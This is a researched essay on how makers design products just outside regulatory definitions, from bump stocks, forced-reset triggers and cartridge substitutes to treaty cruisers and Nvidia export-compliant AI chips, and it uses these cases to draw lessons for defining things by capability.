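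Justice Sotomayor, in dissent, interpreted the same words by what the shooter does. She reasoned that a trigger exists to let a person start the gun firing, so a "single function" of it is one act by which the shooter starts the sequence. A shooter with an M16 pulls the trigger once and keeps pressing it backward, while one with a bump stock pulls once and keeps pressing the rifle forward. In both cases a single act produces continuous fire. She did not think the steady push ruled out a "single function" any more than the steady pull did, and she warned that the majority's reading would let manufacturers get around the law.

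The dissent has the better historical evidence. Frederick used "a single pull of the trigger" and "a single function of the trigger" as equivalents at the hearing, and the House and Senate reports on the bill referred to a single pull. When the justices asked Cargill's lawyer for evidence that people in 1934 understood the statutory phrase to mean the gun's mechanics, he had none. Charles, who filed his history in support of the government, found no sign that lawmakers of the period cared about the inner workings of triggers.

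But this evidence doesn't settle the matter, because Frederick also said that with a pistol "you must release the trigger and pull it again" for a second shot, and with a bump stock the trigger comes free of the finger between shots. On every gun he discussed, one act by the shooter was also one operation of the trigger. Nobody needed to say which of the two "function" meant until a device separated them. This closely matches Schauer's warning about cases that nobody had imagined.

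The majority's best point is that if one pull followed by steady forward pressure counts as a single function, then an AR-15 without a bump stock, bump fired from a belt loop, would seem to be a machine gun too. ATF and the dissenters agreed that it is not. Sotomayor replied that the belt-loop method takes far more strength and skill. That is true, but it makes the definition depend on how hard the shooter has to work, and the text has no measure for that.

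After the decision, a gun's rate of fire is a poor guide to how the law classifies it. The rifle rates below come from the Supreme Court dissent, and the Minigun rate comes from ATF. The rate for a Glock pistol with a "switch", an illegal conversion part, comes from the Congressional Research Service briefing *Forced-Reset Triggers* (2025).

| Gun | Rounds per minute | Machine gun under federal law? |
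|---|---|---|
| AR-15, ordinary shooter | about 60 | no |
| AR-15, professional sport shooter | up to 180 | no |
| AR-15 with a bump stock | 400–800 | no (ATF said yes from 2018 until the 2024 decision) |
| M16 in automatic mode | 700–950 | yes |
| Glock pistol with a switch | up to 1,200 | yes |
| Minigun | up to 6,000 | yes |

Justice Alito joined the majority but conceded that the Congress of 1934 would have seen no material difference between a machine gun and a rifle with a bump stock. He said Congress could remedy this by amending the law. The majority said Congress could have defined machine guns by their rate of fire but chose not to.

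ATF removed its bump-stock language from the regulations in a final rule (Federal Register, 2026) effective 6 May 2026. The rule deletes two sentences from each of three regulations, one interpreting "automatically" and "single function of the trigger" and one naming bump stocks. ATF had received about 965 bump stocks for disposal after the 2018 rule and has offered to return them to the people who surrendered them. The agency expects makers to produce at least 62,000 bump stocks a year.

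The law is still unsettled for bump stocks that use an internal spring instead of the shooter's forward push, which the justices said were not part of the case. These seem to meet the majority's test of a "function" for each shot, but the argument about the shooter's other hand would not apply to them. The new rule does not address them separately, and ATF says it will rely on the statute and the courts.

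### Forced-reset triggers

A forced-reset trigger comes closer still to automatic fire. On an ordinary semi-automatic rifle, the shooter has to ease off the trigger before it can reset. With a forced-reset trigger, the rifle's action pushes the trigger forward against the shooter's finger after each shot. If the shooter keeps pulling, the rifle fires again as soon as the trigger has reset, so the trigger moves back and forth under one continuous pull.

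ATF classified some of these devices as machine guns in 2022 because they allowed more than one shot with "a single, continuous pull of the trigger". In 2023 the government sued Rare Breed Triggers, which sold one called the FRT-15, and a federal court ordered the company to stop selling certain models while the case went on. Gun-rights groups sued the government in Texas. According to the Congressional Research Service, they argued that the trigger resets after every round and must release the hammer separately for each. This is close to the argument that won in *Cargill*.

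In July 2024, five weeks after *Cargill*, the Texas court held that the FRT-15 and a similar product, the Wide-Open Trigger, are not machine guns. The holding follows fairly directly from the *Cargill* majority's account of "function", but it fits less well with what the majority wrote about "automatically". A shooter with a forced-reset trigger has no second task, such as pushing the rifle forward or working a pump, and Thomas had written that holding down the trigger of an automatic rifle does not count as an additional input. If a higher court had read "function" as the dissent did, these devices would probably have qualified as machine guns under both terms.

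On 16 May 2025 the Department of Justice (2025) announced a settlement with Rare Breed, before any higher court could decide. It ended the Texas case, the case against the company and a third over seized devices. According to the announcement, the company agreed not to design its triggers for "any pistol" and to enforce its patents against imitators. The Congressional Research Service describes a narrower promise, covering only handguns whose magazine loads into the grip. The company can still sell triggers for pistols based on the AR-15 and the AK, whose magazines sit in front of the grip.

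The settlement does not change the statute or state law, and it does not stop the federal government from acting against other makers. Bloomberg Law's *States Drop Suit Over DOJ Reversal on Forced Reset Gun Triggers* (2026) reports that more than a dozen states sued in June 2025 to stop ATF from returning seized triggers, and dropped the case in April 2026 after the agency agreed not to return any to those states. Rare Breed has said in court filings that it will not sell the devices there, according to the Washington State Attorney General. In a notice last updated in May 2026, ATF repeats the Texas court's holding that possessing the two products does not violate federal law, and warns that some states prohibit them.

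### What the wording caught and missed

The federal definition of a machine gun has held up well as cartridges have changed. Automatic guns that fired intermediate rounds, or the P90's small high-velocity round, counted as machine guns as soon as they appeared, and nobody had to decide whether their cartridges were pistol or rifle cartridges.

The disputes were all about the words that describe firing. "Trigger" depended on a gun having one, "designed" on a gun's purpose being clear from its construction, and "function" on the shooter's act and the trigger's movement going together. These were safe assumptions in 1934, but a manufacturer who wanted to sell rapid fire without registration only had to find one that no longer held. Anyone who defines an AI model by what it can do will also have to choose words carefully.

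A limit on rate of fire would have covered bump stocks, but it would have reintroduced a numerical threshold, and the rate depends on the shooter. The same AR-15 fires 60 rounds a minute in one person's hands and 180 in another's, so a law would also have to specify who fires the gun in the test. The function of the trigger was itself a proxy for whether a gun let one person fire a stream of bullets, and using it avoided having to decide how many bullets make a stream.

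ATF could not repair the proxy when it failed. In 1982 it read "designed to shoot" broadly enough to cover pistols that were easy to convert to automatic fire. In 2018 it tried to read "function" broadly enough to cover bump stocks, after years of saying that the word did not cover them, and lost in court. Only Congress can change the text, and it did not pass the bills introduced after the Las Vegas shooting or similar ones in 2021 and 2023.

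## How far do gun makers design to stay outside a legal limit?

Gun makers have many times "designed to the line", choosing a product's features so that it falls just outside a regulated category. One cartridge is outside a Californian ban because its case is an eighth of an inch too short. Another gave Italian civilians the performance of a forbidden military pistol round for about forty years. In some cases public danger fell as the law intended, because the legal product was much weaker. In others, makers sold an equally dangerous product under a new label, or buyers moved to something lawmakers had not considered.

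### California's .50 BMG rule

The .50 BMG (Browning machine gun) is a heavy machine-gun cartridge that some long-range rifles also fire. Its muzzle energy of roughly 18,000 J is more than five times that of the full-power round in most general-purpose machine guns. From January 2005, California banned the sale of rifles that fire it, and existing owners had until the end of April 2006 to register theirs.

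The legislature described the cartridge and set no limit on its energy. Under Public.Law's *Penal Code section 30525*, a round is a .50 BMG only if it meets all four measurements, and FindLaw's *California Code, Penal Code* defines a .50 BMG rifle as one that "can fire" such a round. The table compares those measurements with the standard .50 BMG and with two cartridges that makers have offered in its place.

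| | California's definition | .50 BMG | .510 DTC | .416 Barrett |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall length | 5.54 in | 5.45 in (maximum) | 5.41 in (maximum) | 4.65 in (maximum) |
| Bullet diameter | .510–.511 in | .511 in | .511 in | .416 in |
| Diameter of case base | .800–.804 in | .804 in | .802 in | as .50 BMG |
| Case length | 3.91 in | 3.91 in | 3.79 in | 3.29 in |
| Muzzle energy | no limit | about 18,000 J | about 17,300 J | about 12,900 J |

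The dimensions of the first two cartridges come from *50 Browning* (1995) and *510 DTC* (2004), data sheets from C.I.P., the intergovernmental body that standardises ammunition. XXL Reloading's *416 Barrett* gives the lengths and bullet diameter of the third.

California's figure for overall length, 5.54 inches, looks like a mistake. A standard .50 BMG round can be at most 5.45 inches long, so someone may have swapped the last two digits. Read literally, the definition might not cover the .50 BMG, although gun writers and gun-control campaigners both treat the law as an effective ban. According to Giffords, New Jersey's law has the same four measurements, including the 5.54 inches.

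Eric Danis, a French gun maker, created the .510 DTC by shortening the .50 BMG case and moving its shoulder, where the case narrows towards the bullet, about 4 mm nearer the base. A rifle chambered for the .510 DTC cannot fire the banned .50 BMG because the round does not fit. The new cartridge uses the same bullet, and its wider shoulder makes up for the powder space lost in shortening the case. AllOutdoor's *A Frenchman Reinvented the .50-Cal to Beat a Gun Ban!* (2023) puts the energy loss at about 4 per cent.

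C.I.P.'s data sheet for the cartridge dates from May 2004, before California's ban took effect, although AllOutdoor dates the cartridge to 2007. GunWiki's *50 DTC-EDM / 510 DTC Europ*, a shooter's account from 2007 and 2008, gives a more plausible history, in which Danis was getting round a French ban and American companies borrowed the idea when US states began to ban the .50 BMG. Some of them got the chamber dimensions slightly wrong, which produced a second version called .50 DTC. A maker needed only a new barrel to convert an existing rifle, and GunWiki lists five American companies that sold rifles chambered for one version or the other.

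Few people seem to have wanted these rifles. By the end of 2023, AllOutdoor found only one company still making one, at around $10,000, and nobody selling loaded ammunition at retail. Each rifle was about as dangerous as the ones California had banned, but there were not many of them.

California's ban seems to have hurried the .416 Barrett, a substitute that its maker had other reasons to develop. Barrett Firearms, the best-known maker of .50-calibre rifles, kept the base of the .50 BMG case, shortened the case by about five-eighths of an inch and fitted a much narrower bullet. Chris Barrett, who designed the cartridge, told Guthrie (2011) that the California law "prompted us to get the cartridge done". He also said the company had seen long before the law that military and civilian shooters wanted to hit man-sized targets at 2,000 metres and beyond.

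The new .416 round has about 70 per cent of the .50 BMG's energy, but its slim bullet loses speed more slowly. Guthrie reports that it stays faster than sound for 2,150 yards, which helps accuracy because a bullet becomes less stable as it slows through the speed of sound. Guthrie prefers the .416 for hitting a person a mile away, but the .50 BMG is still the better choice for shooting at a vehicle or a storage tank, partly because armies have developed armour-piercing and incendiary rounds for it.

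Whether the ban reduced the danger therefore depends on which use of the rifle California was worried about. Giffords stresses the .50-calibre rifle's power to damage aircraft, armoured vehicles and buildings, and by that standard a buyer who settles for a .416 is less dangerous than one with a .50. But the ban did little to reduce the danger from a distant sniper, and may have increased it.

California has not extended the definition to either cartridge, and the four measurements were still current in December 2025. The shop AR15Discounts offers .416 ammunition to adult residents of the state on its product page, *Barrett Ammo 416 Barrett Range Ammo 452 Grain Boat tail Hollow Point*. Giffords reports that Connecticut bans a single Barrett model by name and that Illinois banned .50-calibre rifles generally in 2023. A bolt-action rifle in .416 appears to fall outside both rules.

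### Would a limit on energy have worked better?

Britain nearly adopted a limit on the muzzle energy of rifles. The Home Office, its interior ministry, proposed a ban by calibre in *Prohibit the purchase, ownership or possession of .50 calibre ‘materiel destruction’ rifles* (2017). The bill that followed would instead have banned any rifle capable of firing a bullet with more than 13,600 J of energy at the muzzle.

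That limit would have covered the .510 DTC, which is well above it whatever the length of its case. The .416 Barrett load that Guthrie tested produces about 12,900 J, roughly 5 per cent under the British limit. Guthrie notes that the load was below the cartridge's maximum pressure and that the case had room for more powder. A stronger load might therefore push the same rifle over the limit, and because the bill covered what a rifle was "capable of discharging", the police would have had to decide which loads to consider.

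Gun makers never had to design around the proposed ban. According to the Home Office's *Firearms Act 1968* (2022), 78 per cent of consultation respondents opposed it, and the government withdrew it in favour of stricter storage rules. The dispute concerned 138 rifles held by 128 target shooters.

An energy limit tracks danger much more closely than a limit on the length of a cartridge case. To escape it, a maker has to give up some power, whereas Danis gave up almost none. But an energy limit leaves out accuracy and range, the qualities Barrett was trying to improve, and it is harder to test, because an inspector has to fire a rifle to find its muzzle energy.

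### Italy's other nine millimetre

Italy restricted civilian access to the 9 × 19 mm cartridge, the standard military and police pistol round, because it was a military calibre. *Modifica all’articolo 2 della legge 18 aprile 1975, n. 110* (Candura, Romeo and colleagues, 2019) summarises the 1975 weapons law as prohibiting the manufacture, import and sale of semi-automatic or repeating handguns chambered for that cartridge, with exceptions for the armed forces and for export. The written prohibition may be more recent than 1975. Caccia Passione's *arms parabellum an amendment to the European law opens the sale of*, an article in an Italian hunting magazine, describes the ban as official practice that became written law only in 2010.

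The substitute was the 9 × 21 mm. Israel Military Industries developed it around 1980 by lengthening the 9 × 19 mm case by 2 mm and seating the bullet slightly deeper, according to XXL Reloading. The finished round is therefore about the same length as the original and fits a pistol of the same size. The Firearm Blog's *Italian Parliament Approves 9 Luger for Pistols* calls the two cartridges ballistically equivalent.

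Unlike the niche .510 DTC, the 9 × 21 mm was widely used. The Firearm Blog describes it as arguably the most common calibre in Italy, where people called it "the nine". Manufacturers offered most common pistols in it, or shops converted them. Its forerunners included 9 mm pistols that some sellers had converted to an older 7.65 mm cartridge, and a round called the .45 Hirtenberger Patrone, which stood in for the restricted American .45 for a little more than a decade.

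In 2021 Beretta introduced the PMXs, a semi-automatic version of its police submachine gun. *Beretta Previews the New PMXs 9mm* (2021) reports that the Italian civilian version used 9 × 21 mm because Italy restricted the 9 × 19 mm round. Losing automatic fire mattered, but the change of cartridge made almost no difference to the gun's performance.

The Italian parliament responded in December 2021 by deleting the prohibition on 9 × 19 mm handguns, in an article that Consorzio Armaioli Italiani's *Legge 23 dicembre 2021, n. 238* (2022) reproduces. Candura and other senators had argued that these handguns were not really weapons of war and that most of the world used them for sport. Beretta's gun is now available in both calibres, according to all4shooters' *Beretta PMXs, the heir to the PM12 submachine gun*.

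If the rule was meant to limit the power of civilian pistols, it had no effect for most of the time it was in force. Caccia Passione mentions the 9 × 19 mm round's penetration and the danger of ricochets indoors as reasons for the ban, but a 9 × 21 mm bullet has much the same properties. A better defence of the rule is that a country may want to keep army ammunition out of civilian hands, and a separate civilian cartridge makes stray military rounds easier to recognise. The 2021 law gives some support to this reading. When it lifted the ban on the handguns, it also required 9 × 19 mm ammunition meant for the armed forces to carry a NATO mark or another identifying mark, which is a more direct way to distinguish military rounds.

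### Britain's self-loading rifles

Since 1988 British law has prohibited self-loading and pump-action rifles, except those chambered for .22 rimfire cartridges. Makers now sell self-loading .22 rifles that look like military ones, such as Smith & Wesson's M&P15-22, which copies the outline and controls of an AR-15. This superficially resembles the Italian case, since makers are selling a version of a banned gun in a permitted cartridge.

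The difference is in how much power the buyer gives up. A common .22 rimfire round has a muzzle energy of less than 200 J, around a tenth of what an AR-15's usual cartridge produces. A maker cannot easily close that gap, because the firing pin has to crush the rim of a rimfire case to set off the priming compound inside it. The metal must therefore be thin, which limits the pressure it can withstand. Changing the case length of a 9 mm pistol cartridge by 2 mm has no comparable effect on the pistol's power.

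It would be odd to call these rifles avoidance, because Parliament wrote the exemption into the law and buyers used it. Parliament exempted .22 rimfire again when it tightened the rules on rapid-firing rifles in the *Offensive Weapons Act 2019* (2019), decades after the first ban. A .22 can still kill, and a rifle that looks military may frighten people as much as a real military rifle. But if the aim was to remove fast-firing rifles with military power, buyers' move to these rifles is a sign that the law worked.

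Two other designs, the MARS rifle and the lever-release rifle, were much closer to avoidance. Mercer, then secretary general of Britain's National Rifle Association (separate from the American one), explains how they work in *Prohibition of the Possession of MARS and Lever Release Firearms*. In both designs, as in many ordinary semi-automatic rifles, gas from the fired cartridge drives the mechanism back and ejects the empty case, but the mechanism then stops at the rear instead of springing forward to load the next round. On a MARS (manually activated release system) rifle, the shooter pulls the trigger once to let the mechanism run forward and load, and a second time to fire. A lever-release rifle has a separate control for the loading step.

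The shooter thus triggered each reload, so the rifle was not legally "self-loading", even though its mechanism did nearly all of the reloading. The Home Office said in 2017 that the MARS rifle "uses a system that avoids that classification" and could fire much faster than an ordinary bolt-action rifle, which the shooter works by hand. It also kept its full-power ammunition. According to the NRA's *Surrender of MARS and Lever Release rifles under OWA 2019*, the MARS rifles came in 5.56 mm and 7.62 × 39 mm, and the lever-release rifles in four calibres up to .308, a full-power rifle round.

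Parliament moved the test to an earlier step in the cycle, the extraction of the empty case. The 2019 act covers any rifle, other than a .22 rimfire, that extracts the case with energy from the propellant gas, including energy stored in a spring, no matter how the next round is loaded. Rifles that the shooter opens and closes entirely by hand, including fast "straight-pull" designs, remain legal. Makers could still look for a quicker way to work a rifle by hand, but they can no longer use gas-powered extraction, which gave the two designs most of their speed.

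The surrender scheme produced a count, which is rare in this field. Owners handed in 1,000 lever-release rifles and 133 MARS rifles for about £3 million in compensation, according to government totals reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Offensive Weapons*. In 2017 the government had estimated that private owners held around 400 MARS rifles, but it gave no figure for lever-release rifles. Some owners may have kept theirs. Mercer wrote shortly before possession became a crime in July 2021 that many more might still be on owners' certificates.

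### Sixteen, eighteen and twenty-six inches

US federal law uses barrel length as a proxy for how easily a person can conceal a gun. An owner or maker must register a rifle with a barrel under 16 inches, a shotgun with a barrel under 18 inches, and any weapon made from either that is less than 26 inches long overall. The 1934 bill at first covered pistols and revolvers as well as short shotguns, but Congress dropped ordinary handguns and kept the controls on shortened long guns. As a result, federal law treats a rifle with a 15-inch barrel more strictly than a pocket pistol.

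A maker can stay outside these limits without lengthening the barrel, because the legal definitions of "rifle" and "shotgun" cover only guns meant to be fired from the shoulder. The Mossberg 590 Shockwave, on sale since 2017, is a pump-action 12-gauge gun with a barrel of about 14 inches, 4 inches under the limit for a shotgun. It is made with a curved grip and has never had a shoulder stock, so it is not a shotgun under federal law.

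Federal law also has a category, "any other weapon", for concealable guns that fit nowhere else. ATF has treated a gun of this type as too long to conceal if it measures at least 26 inches. The Shockwave is about 26.4 inches long, so it falls outside this category, and it avoids the rules on short-barreled shotguns because the maker left off the stock. It fires the same shells as a full-length shotgun, but is harder to aim and control without a stock. Congress had been thinking of criminals who saw down shotguns, and evidently not of a factory-made gun with the same short barrel and no stock.

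Pistol braces exploit the same definition on a much larger scale. A brace attaches to the back of a large pistol, often one based on the AR-15, and was originally meant to strap the gun to the shooter's forearm. Many braces also work well against the shoulder. A braced pistol with a 10-inch barrel handles much like a short-barrelled rifle, but its owner did not have to register it as long as ATF accepted that the brace was not a stock.

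ATF accepted pistol braces for years and then changed its position, as it had with bump stocks. Its January 2023 rule would have classed a braced pistol as a rifle if features such as the brace's rear surface, the gun's weight and the maker's advertising showed that it was meant to be fired from the shoulder. The agency estimated that about 3 million braced pistols were in circulation, and other estimates were several times higher. A federal court in Texas set the rule aside in June 2024. Even by ATF's estimate, braced pistols are a mass-market product, and they are the clearest American example of buyers getting nearly all of what a limit was supposed to control.

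California has extended its rules to some guns that fall between the federal categories. Its list of assault weapons, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, includes any semi-automatic centrefire firearm "that is not a rifle, pistol, or shotgun" and is less than 30 inches long. This entry does not cover a pump-action Shockwave, because it is not semi-automatic.

Makers now have much less reason to design around the federal limits. The Justice Department has decided to stop enforcing registration, and the tax on making or transferring a short-barrelled rifle or shotgun fell from $200 to zero on 1 January 2026. If makers now switch from braces and stockless shotguns to ordinary short guns with stocks, that would be good evidence that the law had produced the odd designs. Continued sales of those designs would mean that some buyers liked them for their own sake.

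### Feature lists and import points

The federal assault weapons ban of 1994 named some guns and defined others by their features. A semi-automatic rifle that took a detachable magazine was an assault weapon if it also had at least two of these features: a folding or telescoping stock, a prominent pistol grip, a bayonet mount, a flash suppressor or a barrel threaded for one, and a grenade launcher. A maker could keep one of these features and stay outside the feature test.

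Most companies kept the pistol grip on their AR-15-type rifles but removed the bayonet mount and flash suppressor. These rifles fired the same cartridge at the same rate from the same magazines. Intratec, whose TEC-9 pistol descended from the KG-9 that ATF had classed as a machine gun in 1982, removed the threads from the barrel and renamed the pistol the AB-10, for "After Ban". Congress never tightened the feature test, and the ban expired in 2004. The features were poor proxies because a maker could remove one without changing how the gun fired. A folding stock does make a rifle easier to hide, but a bayonet mount has little to do with gun crime.

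California later made its own test stricter, so that a rifle with a detachable magazine needed only one listed feature to fall under it. Makers responded with the "bullet button", which the California Attorney General's *Initial Statement of Reasons* defines as a recessed magazine release that the user can press only with a tool. The tip of a bullet works as the tool, so shooters could still change magazines quickly, but makers argued that a magazine needing a tool was not detachable. The state then defined a fixed magazine as one that nobody can remove without taking apart the gun's action. As with Britain's lever-release rifles, the second definition describes the mechanism more closely and is harder to design around.

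In 1968 Congress restricted imported handguns to those suitable for sport. Federal officials judged suitability with a scorecard that gave points for size, weight and features such as adjustable sights. A pistol also had to be at least 4 inches high, among other minimum dimensions, and the Walther PPK, a small German pistol, was slightly too short.

Walther put the PPK's barrel and slide on the taller frame of an older model, the PP, and exported the combination as the PPK/S. The new pistol was slightly bigger, heavier and harder to conceal, and its longer grip held one more cartridge. The importer later arranged for an American factory to make the original PPK. The import rule did not cover pistols made in America, so the scorecard affected where the small pistol came from more than whether Americans could buy one.

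### How much of the market moves?

These cases cannot show how often a legal limit leads to a redesign, because they are a poor sample. Gun magazines and enthusiasts' websites cover ingenious designs, but they rarely cover a company that read a new law and quietly stopped selling a rifle. Designs that avoid a limit but sell badly are also forgotten sooner than those that sell well.

The few counts available vary widely. In 2017 the Home Office said that the 64 rifles in .50 calibre and the estimated 400 MARS rifles made up 0.07 per cent of all registered rifles. On that basis, the 1,133 rifles that owners later surrendered would be a little under 0.2 per cent. By contrast, the United States has millions of braced pistols, and a 9 × 21 mm cartridge was perhaps the most popular in Italy.

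Two things seem to explain most of this spread. The first is how many people wanted the forbidden product. Almost every pistol shooter in Italy had a use for an ordinary 9 mm, whereas few people anywhere want a 25-pound rifle whose ammunition costs several dollars a shot. The second is how much more the substitute costs and how much worse it performs. A 9 × 21 mm pistol cost almost no more than an ordinary 9 mm and performed almost as well. A .510 DTC rifle worked almost as well as a .50 BMG, but its owner had to make the ammunition.

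A product may also end up just outside a law's reach by accident. Federal law puts special controls on most guns with a bore wider than half an inch, and the .50 BMG just fits within that limit. Yet the cartridge dates from around the end of the First World War, roughly half a century before Congress adopted the limit. Showing that a maker designed to a limit requires a date, a statement or a change in the product that the law explains better than demand does. The PPK/S easily meets that test, but the .416 Barrett meets it only in part because its designer cited both the law and demand.

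## What happened when warships and AI chips were limited by numbers?

In 1922, five naval powers limited cruisers to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, and all five then built cruisers of about that size. In October 2022, the United States restricted exports of its fastest AI chips to China. About a month later, Nvidia, the leading maker, had a version ready for Chinese buyers that fell just outside the restrictions. The evidence here is better than it is for firearms, because historians know the armament and approximate weight of every large cruiser from the period, and the main specifications of Nvidia's chips are public.

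### Ten thousand tons and eight inches

In the Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922, the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy tried to stop a race in battleships. The treaty capped each navy's total tonnage of capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers, so the negotiators had to define where capital ships began. Any warship other than an aircraft carrier counted against the cap if it was heavier than 10,000 tons or had a gun with a bore wider than 8 inches. Each navy could build as many ships within those limits as it could afford.

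Cruisers were the largest ships below the limit. These fast, medium-sized warships scouted for the fleet and protected or raided merchant shipping. Most cruisers afloat in 1922 were well under 10,000 tons and had guns of about 6 inches. The limit was higher because Britain did not want to scrap its newly built Hawkins class, which had 7.5-inch guns and weighed nearly 10,000 tons.

The limit, which had spared a few unusual ships, then became the normal size for new ones. According to *Warships After London*, a naval history published by Pen & Sword, the treaty led countries to compete in building "treaty cruisers" of the maximum tonnage with several 8-inch guns, and France and Japan especially used them to make up for their smaller battle fleets. The United States eventually built 18 cruisers of roughly this type, Britain 13 (two of them for Australia), Japan 8, and France and Italy 7 each.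 No navy wanted to send a 7,000-ton cruiser against a 10,000-ton one, so once one country built to the limit, the others more or less had to follow. Britain tried a cheaper design of about 8,250 tons with six guns but built only two.

Weight was the harder limit to meet. Making a gun with an 8-inch bore is easy, but 10,000 tons was too little for a ship with eight or ten such guns, a speed above 30 knots and armour that would stop another cruiser's shells. The treaty eased the limit a little by counting "standard" displacement, which left out fuel and reserve boiler water. Britain's County class weighed around 14,000 tons fully loaded. The first American treaty cruisers, the Pensacola class, had thin armour and came out at only 9,100 tons, because their designers had overestimated the weight. Some of the best-balanced treaty cruisers broke the limit. Japan's Myōkō class had ten guns, a 4-inch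 armour belt and a speed of over 35 knots, but its standard displacement was 11,633 tons. Italy's Zara class was also well over 10,000 tons.

### The 6.1-inch line and the Mogami class

The London Naval Treaty of April 1930 capped the total tonnage of cruisers, although France and Italy did not accept that part. The text held by the National Library of New Zealand defines a cruiser as a surface warship, other than a capital ship or carrier, of more than 1,850 tons or with a gun above 5.1 inches. The treaty classed cruisers with a gun above 6.1 inches as heavy and the rest as light. The 6.1-inch limit is equal to 155 mm, a calibre the French navy used. EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty* lists each country's tonnage limit for each class.

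| | Heavy cruisers (tons) | Light cruisers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 180,000 | 143,500 |
| Britain | 146,800 | 192,200 |
| Japan | 108,400 | 100,450 |

Japan's allowance for heavy cruisers exactly matched the twelve it already had or was building, eight at a declared 10,000 tons each and four at a declared 7,100. It could add no more cruisers with 8-inch guns until the old ones were due for replacement. But as it retired older light cruisers, it would have room for about 51,000 tons of new light cruisers. The treaty did not limit how many guns a light cruiser carried or require it to be smaller than a heavy one.

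The Japanese navy divided this tonnage among six ships. The first four were the Mogami class, laid down from 1931, each with fifteen guns of exactly 6.1 inches in five triple turrets. Japan's earlier light cruisers had typically carried seven 5.5-inch guns. Japan declared the new ships at 8,500 tons, but its designers had planned for about 9,500, and the finished ships had a standard displacement of roughly 11,000. That was about 30 per cent over the declared figure and 10 per cent over the limit for any cruiser. The hulls were still too light for what they carried, and the navy had to strengthen and widen them.

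From 1939 Japan replaced the five triple turrets with five twin turrets of 8-inch guns. The designers had planned for this, so the new turrets fitted the old positions. The 6.1-inch shell weighed about 56 kg and the 8-inch shell about 126 kg, so a full salvo rose from about 840 kg to 1,260 kg. The smaller guns made up some of the difference by firing faster. The main gain was in range and armour penetration. The navy reused the old turrets on other ships, including the battleships Yamato and Musashi.

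Changing the guns broke no agreement that still bound Japan, because both treaties had expired at the end of 1936. Japan had given notice of withdrawal from the Washington treaty on 29 December 1934 and left the next naval conference on 15 January 1936, according to Cultural Japan, a catalogue of Japanese documents. But Japan did breach the tonnage limit, because Mogami was over it when the ship entered service in July 1935, while the treaties were still in force.

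The United States and Britain copied the idea. The American Brooklyn class had fifteen 6-inch guns and the British Southampton class had twelve, and both were much larger than earlier light cruisers. A limit meant to keep light cruisers modest had led to ships about as big as heavy cruisers. A third treaty, in 1936, tried to correct this by limiting new light cruisers to 8,000 tons and banning new heavy cruisers until 1943 (text in the National Library of New Zealand). Japan did not sign it, and in February 1938 refused to tell the other powers what it was building.

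The treaty makers did better with small aircraft carriers. The 1922 treaty counted only carriers above 10,000 tons, so Japan laid down the Ryūjō in 1929 at a planned 8,000 tons. The 1930 treaty, signed before the ship was finished, counted carriers of any size. It also barred carriers of 10,000 tons or less from carrying guns above 6.1 inches, according to NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*. The revision worked because a conference happened to be due and Japan was still willing to sign.

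### The chip rule of October 2022

The US government imposed its limits on AI chips unilaterally, and they apply to private companies. The first was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a Commerce Department rule that required a licence to send certain chips to China. Officials wanted to slow China's use of AI in weapons, surveillance and military planning. They could not tell what a chip would be used for, so they took its speed as a proxy.

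A chip needed a licence if it reached two limits at once, one of them on interconnect bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can exchange with other chips each second. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) gives this limit as 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s), counting both directions together and excluding traffic with the chip's own working memory. Bandwidth matters because developers train a large model on thousands of chips at once. Each chip does part of the calculation and must keep exchanging results with the others, so slow links leave chips waiting for data.

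The other limit was on arithmetic. The bureau now calls the measure total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second, that the chip can perform at its theoretical best. Each step is a multiplication and an addition, hence the 2. The bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers the chip is working on. Chips process shorter numbers faster, so multiplying by the length makes the results comparable, and the highest result counts. Nvidia's A100, on sale since 2020, can do 156 trillion of these steps per second on 16-bit numbers:

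2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992

The A100 was just over the processing-performance limit of 4,800 and exactly at the link-speed limit of 600 GB/s. The officials had evidently chosen both numbers to fit it, much as the negotiators of 1922 had fitted their limits to the Hawkins-class cruisers.

The rule covered only chips that reached both limits, so a maker could avoid it by reducing either one. Nvidia made the A800 by slowing the A100's links to 400 GB/s. In 2023 it made the H800 the same way, slowing the links of its next chip, the H100, from 900 GB/s to 400 GB/s. By the bureau's measure, neither chip lost any arithmetic speed.

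### What the slower links cost

Chinese companies bought these chips in large numbers. In the best-documented case, the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in about two months. V3 was competitive with the leading American models from earlier that year.

DeepSeek's engineers found ways to compensate for the slow links between chips. They reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for managing traffic over these links, limited how many machines the data for any one token could travel to, and scheduled the calculation so that most of the exchange happened while the chips were busy with other work. This recovered much of what the export rule had taken away, but it required a good deal of skilled labour and left fewer processing units for calculation.

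The controls did have an effect. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the embargo on high-end chips. With more H100s, DeepSeek could presumably have trained bigger models or run more experiments. But the link limit by itself was weak, because it restricted a feature that good engineers could work around and did not restrict the arithmetic that the chips were made to do.

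### The 2023 rule and the chips made for it

The Bureau of Industry and Security changed its limits in October 2023, in a rule effective that November. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), officials explained that they had learned of other chips with "nearly comparable" ability to train AI models. According to the National Law Review, they dropped the link test, so a TPP of 4,800 was now enough on its own to require a licence. The A800 and H800 both needed licences under the new rule.

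The bureau also added a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without it, a maker could have sold smaller chips, each with a TPP under 4,800, and the buyer could have combined enough of them to match a restricted chip. A small chip made with the latest technology does about as much arithmetic per square millimetre as a large one, so a density limit covers both.

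A data-centre chip now needed a licence if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. Companies could export some slower chips to China after notifying the bureau, which had 25 days to object. These chips had a TPP from 2,400 to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 to 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 to 5.92. Chips that makers did not design or market for data centres, such as those in gaming cards, were exempt if their TPP was below 4,800.

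The table applies both rules to six Nvidia chips, using the company's published speeds and the usual figures for chip area.

| Chip | TPP | Links (GB/s) | Performance density | Licence under 2022 rule? | Licence under 2023 rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | yes | yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | no | yes |
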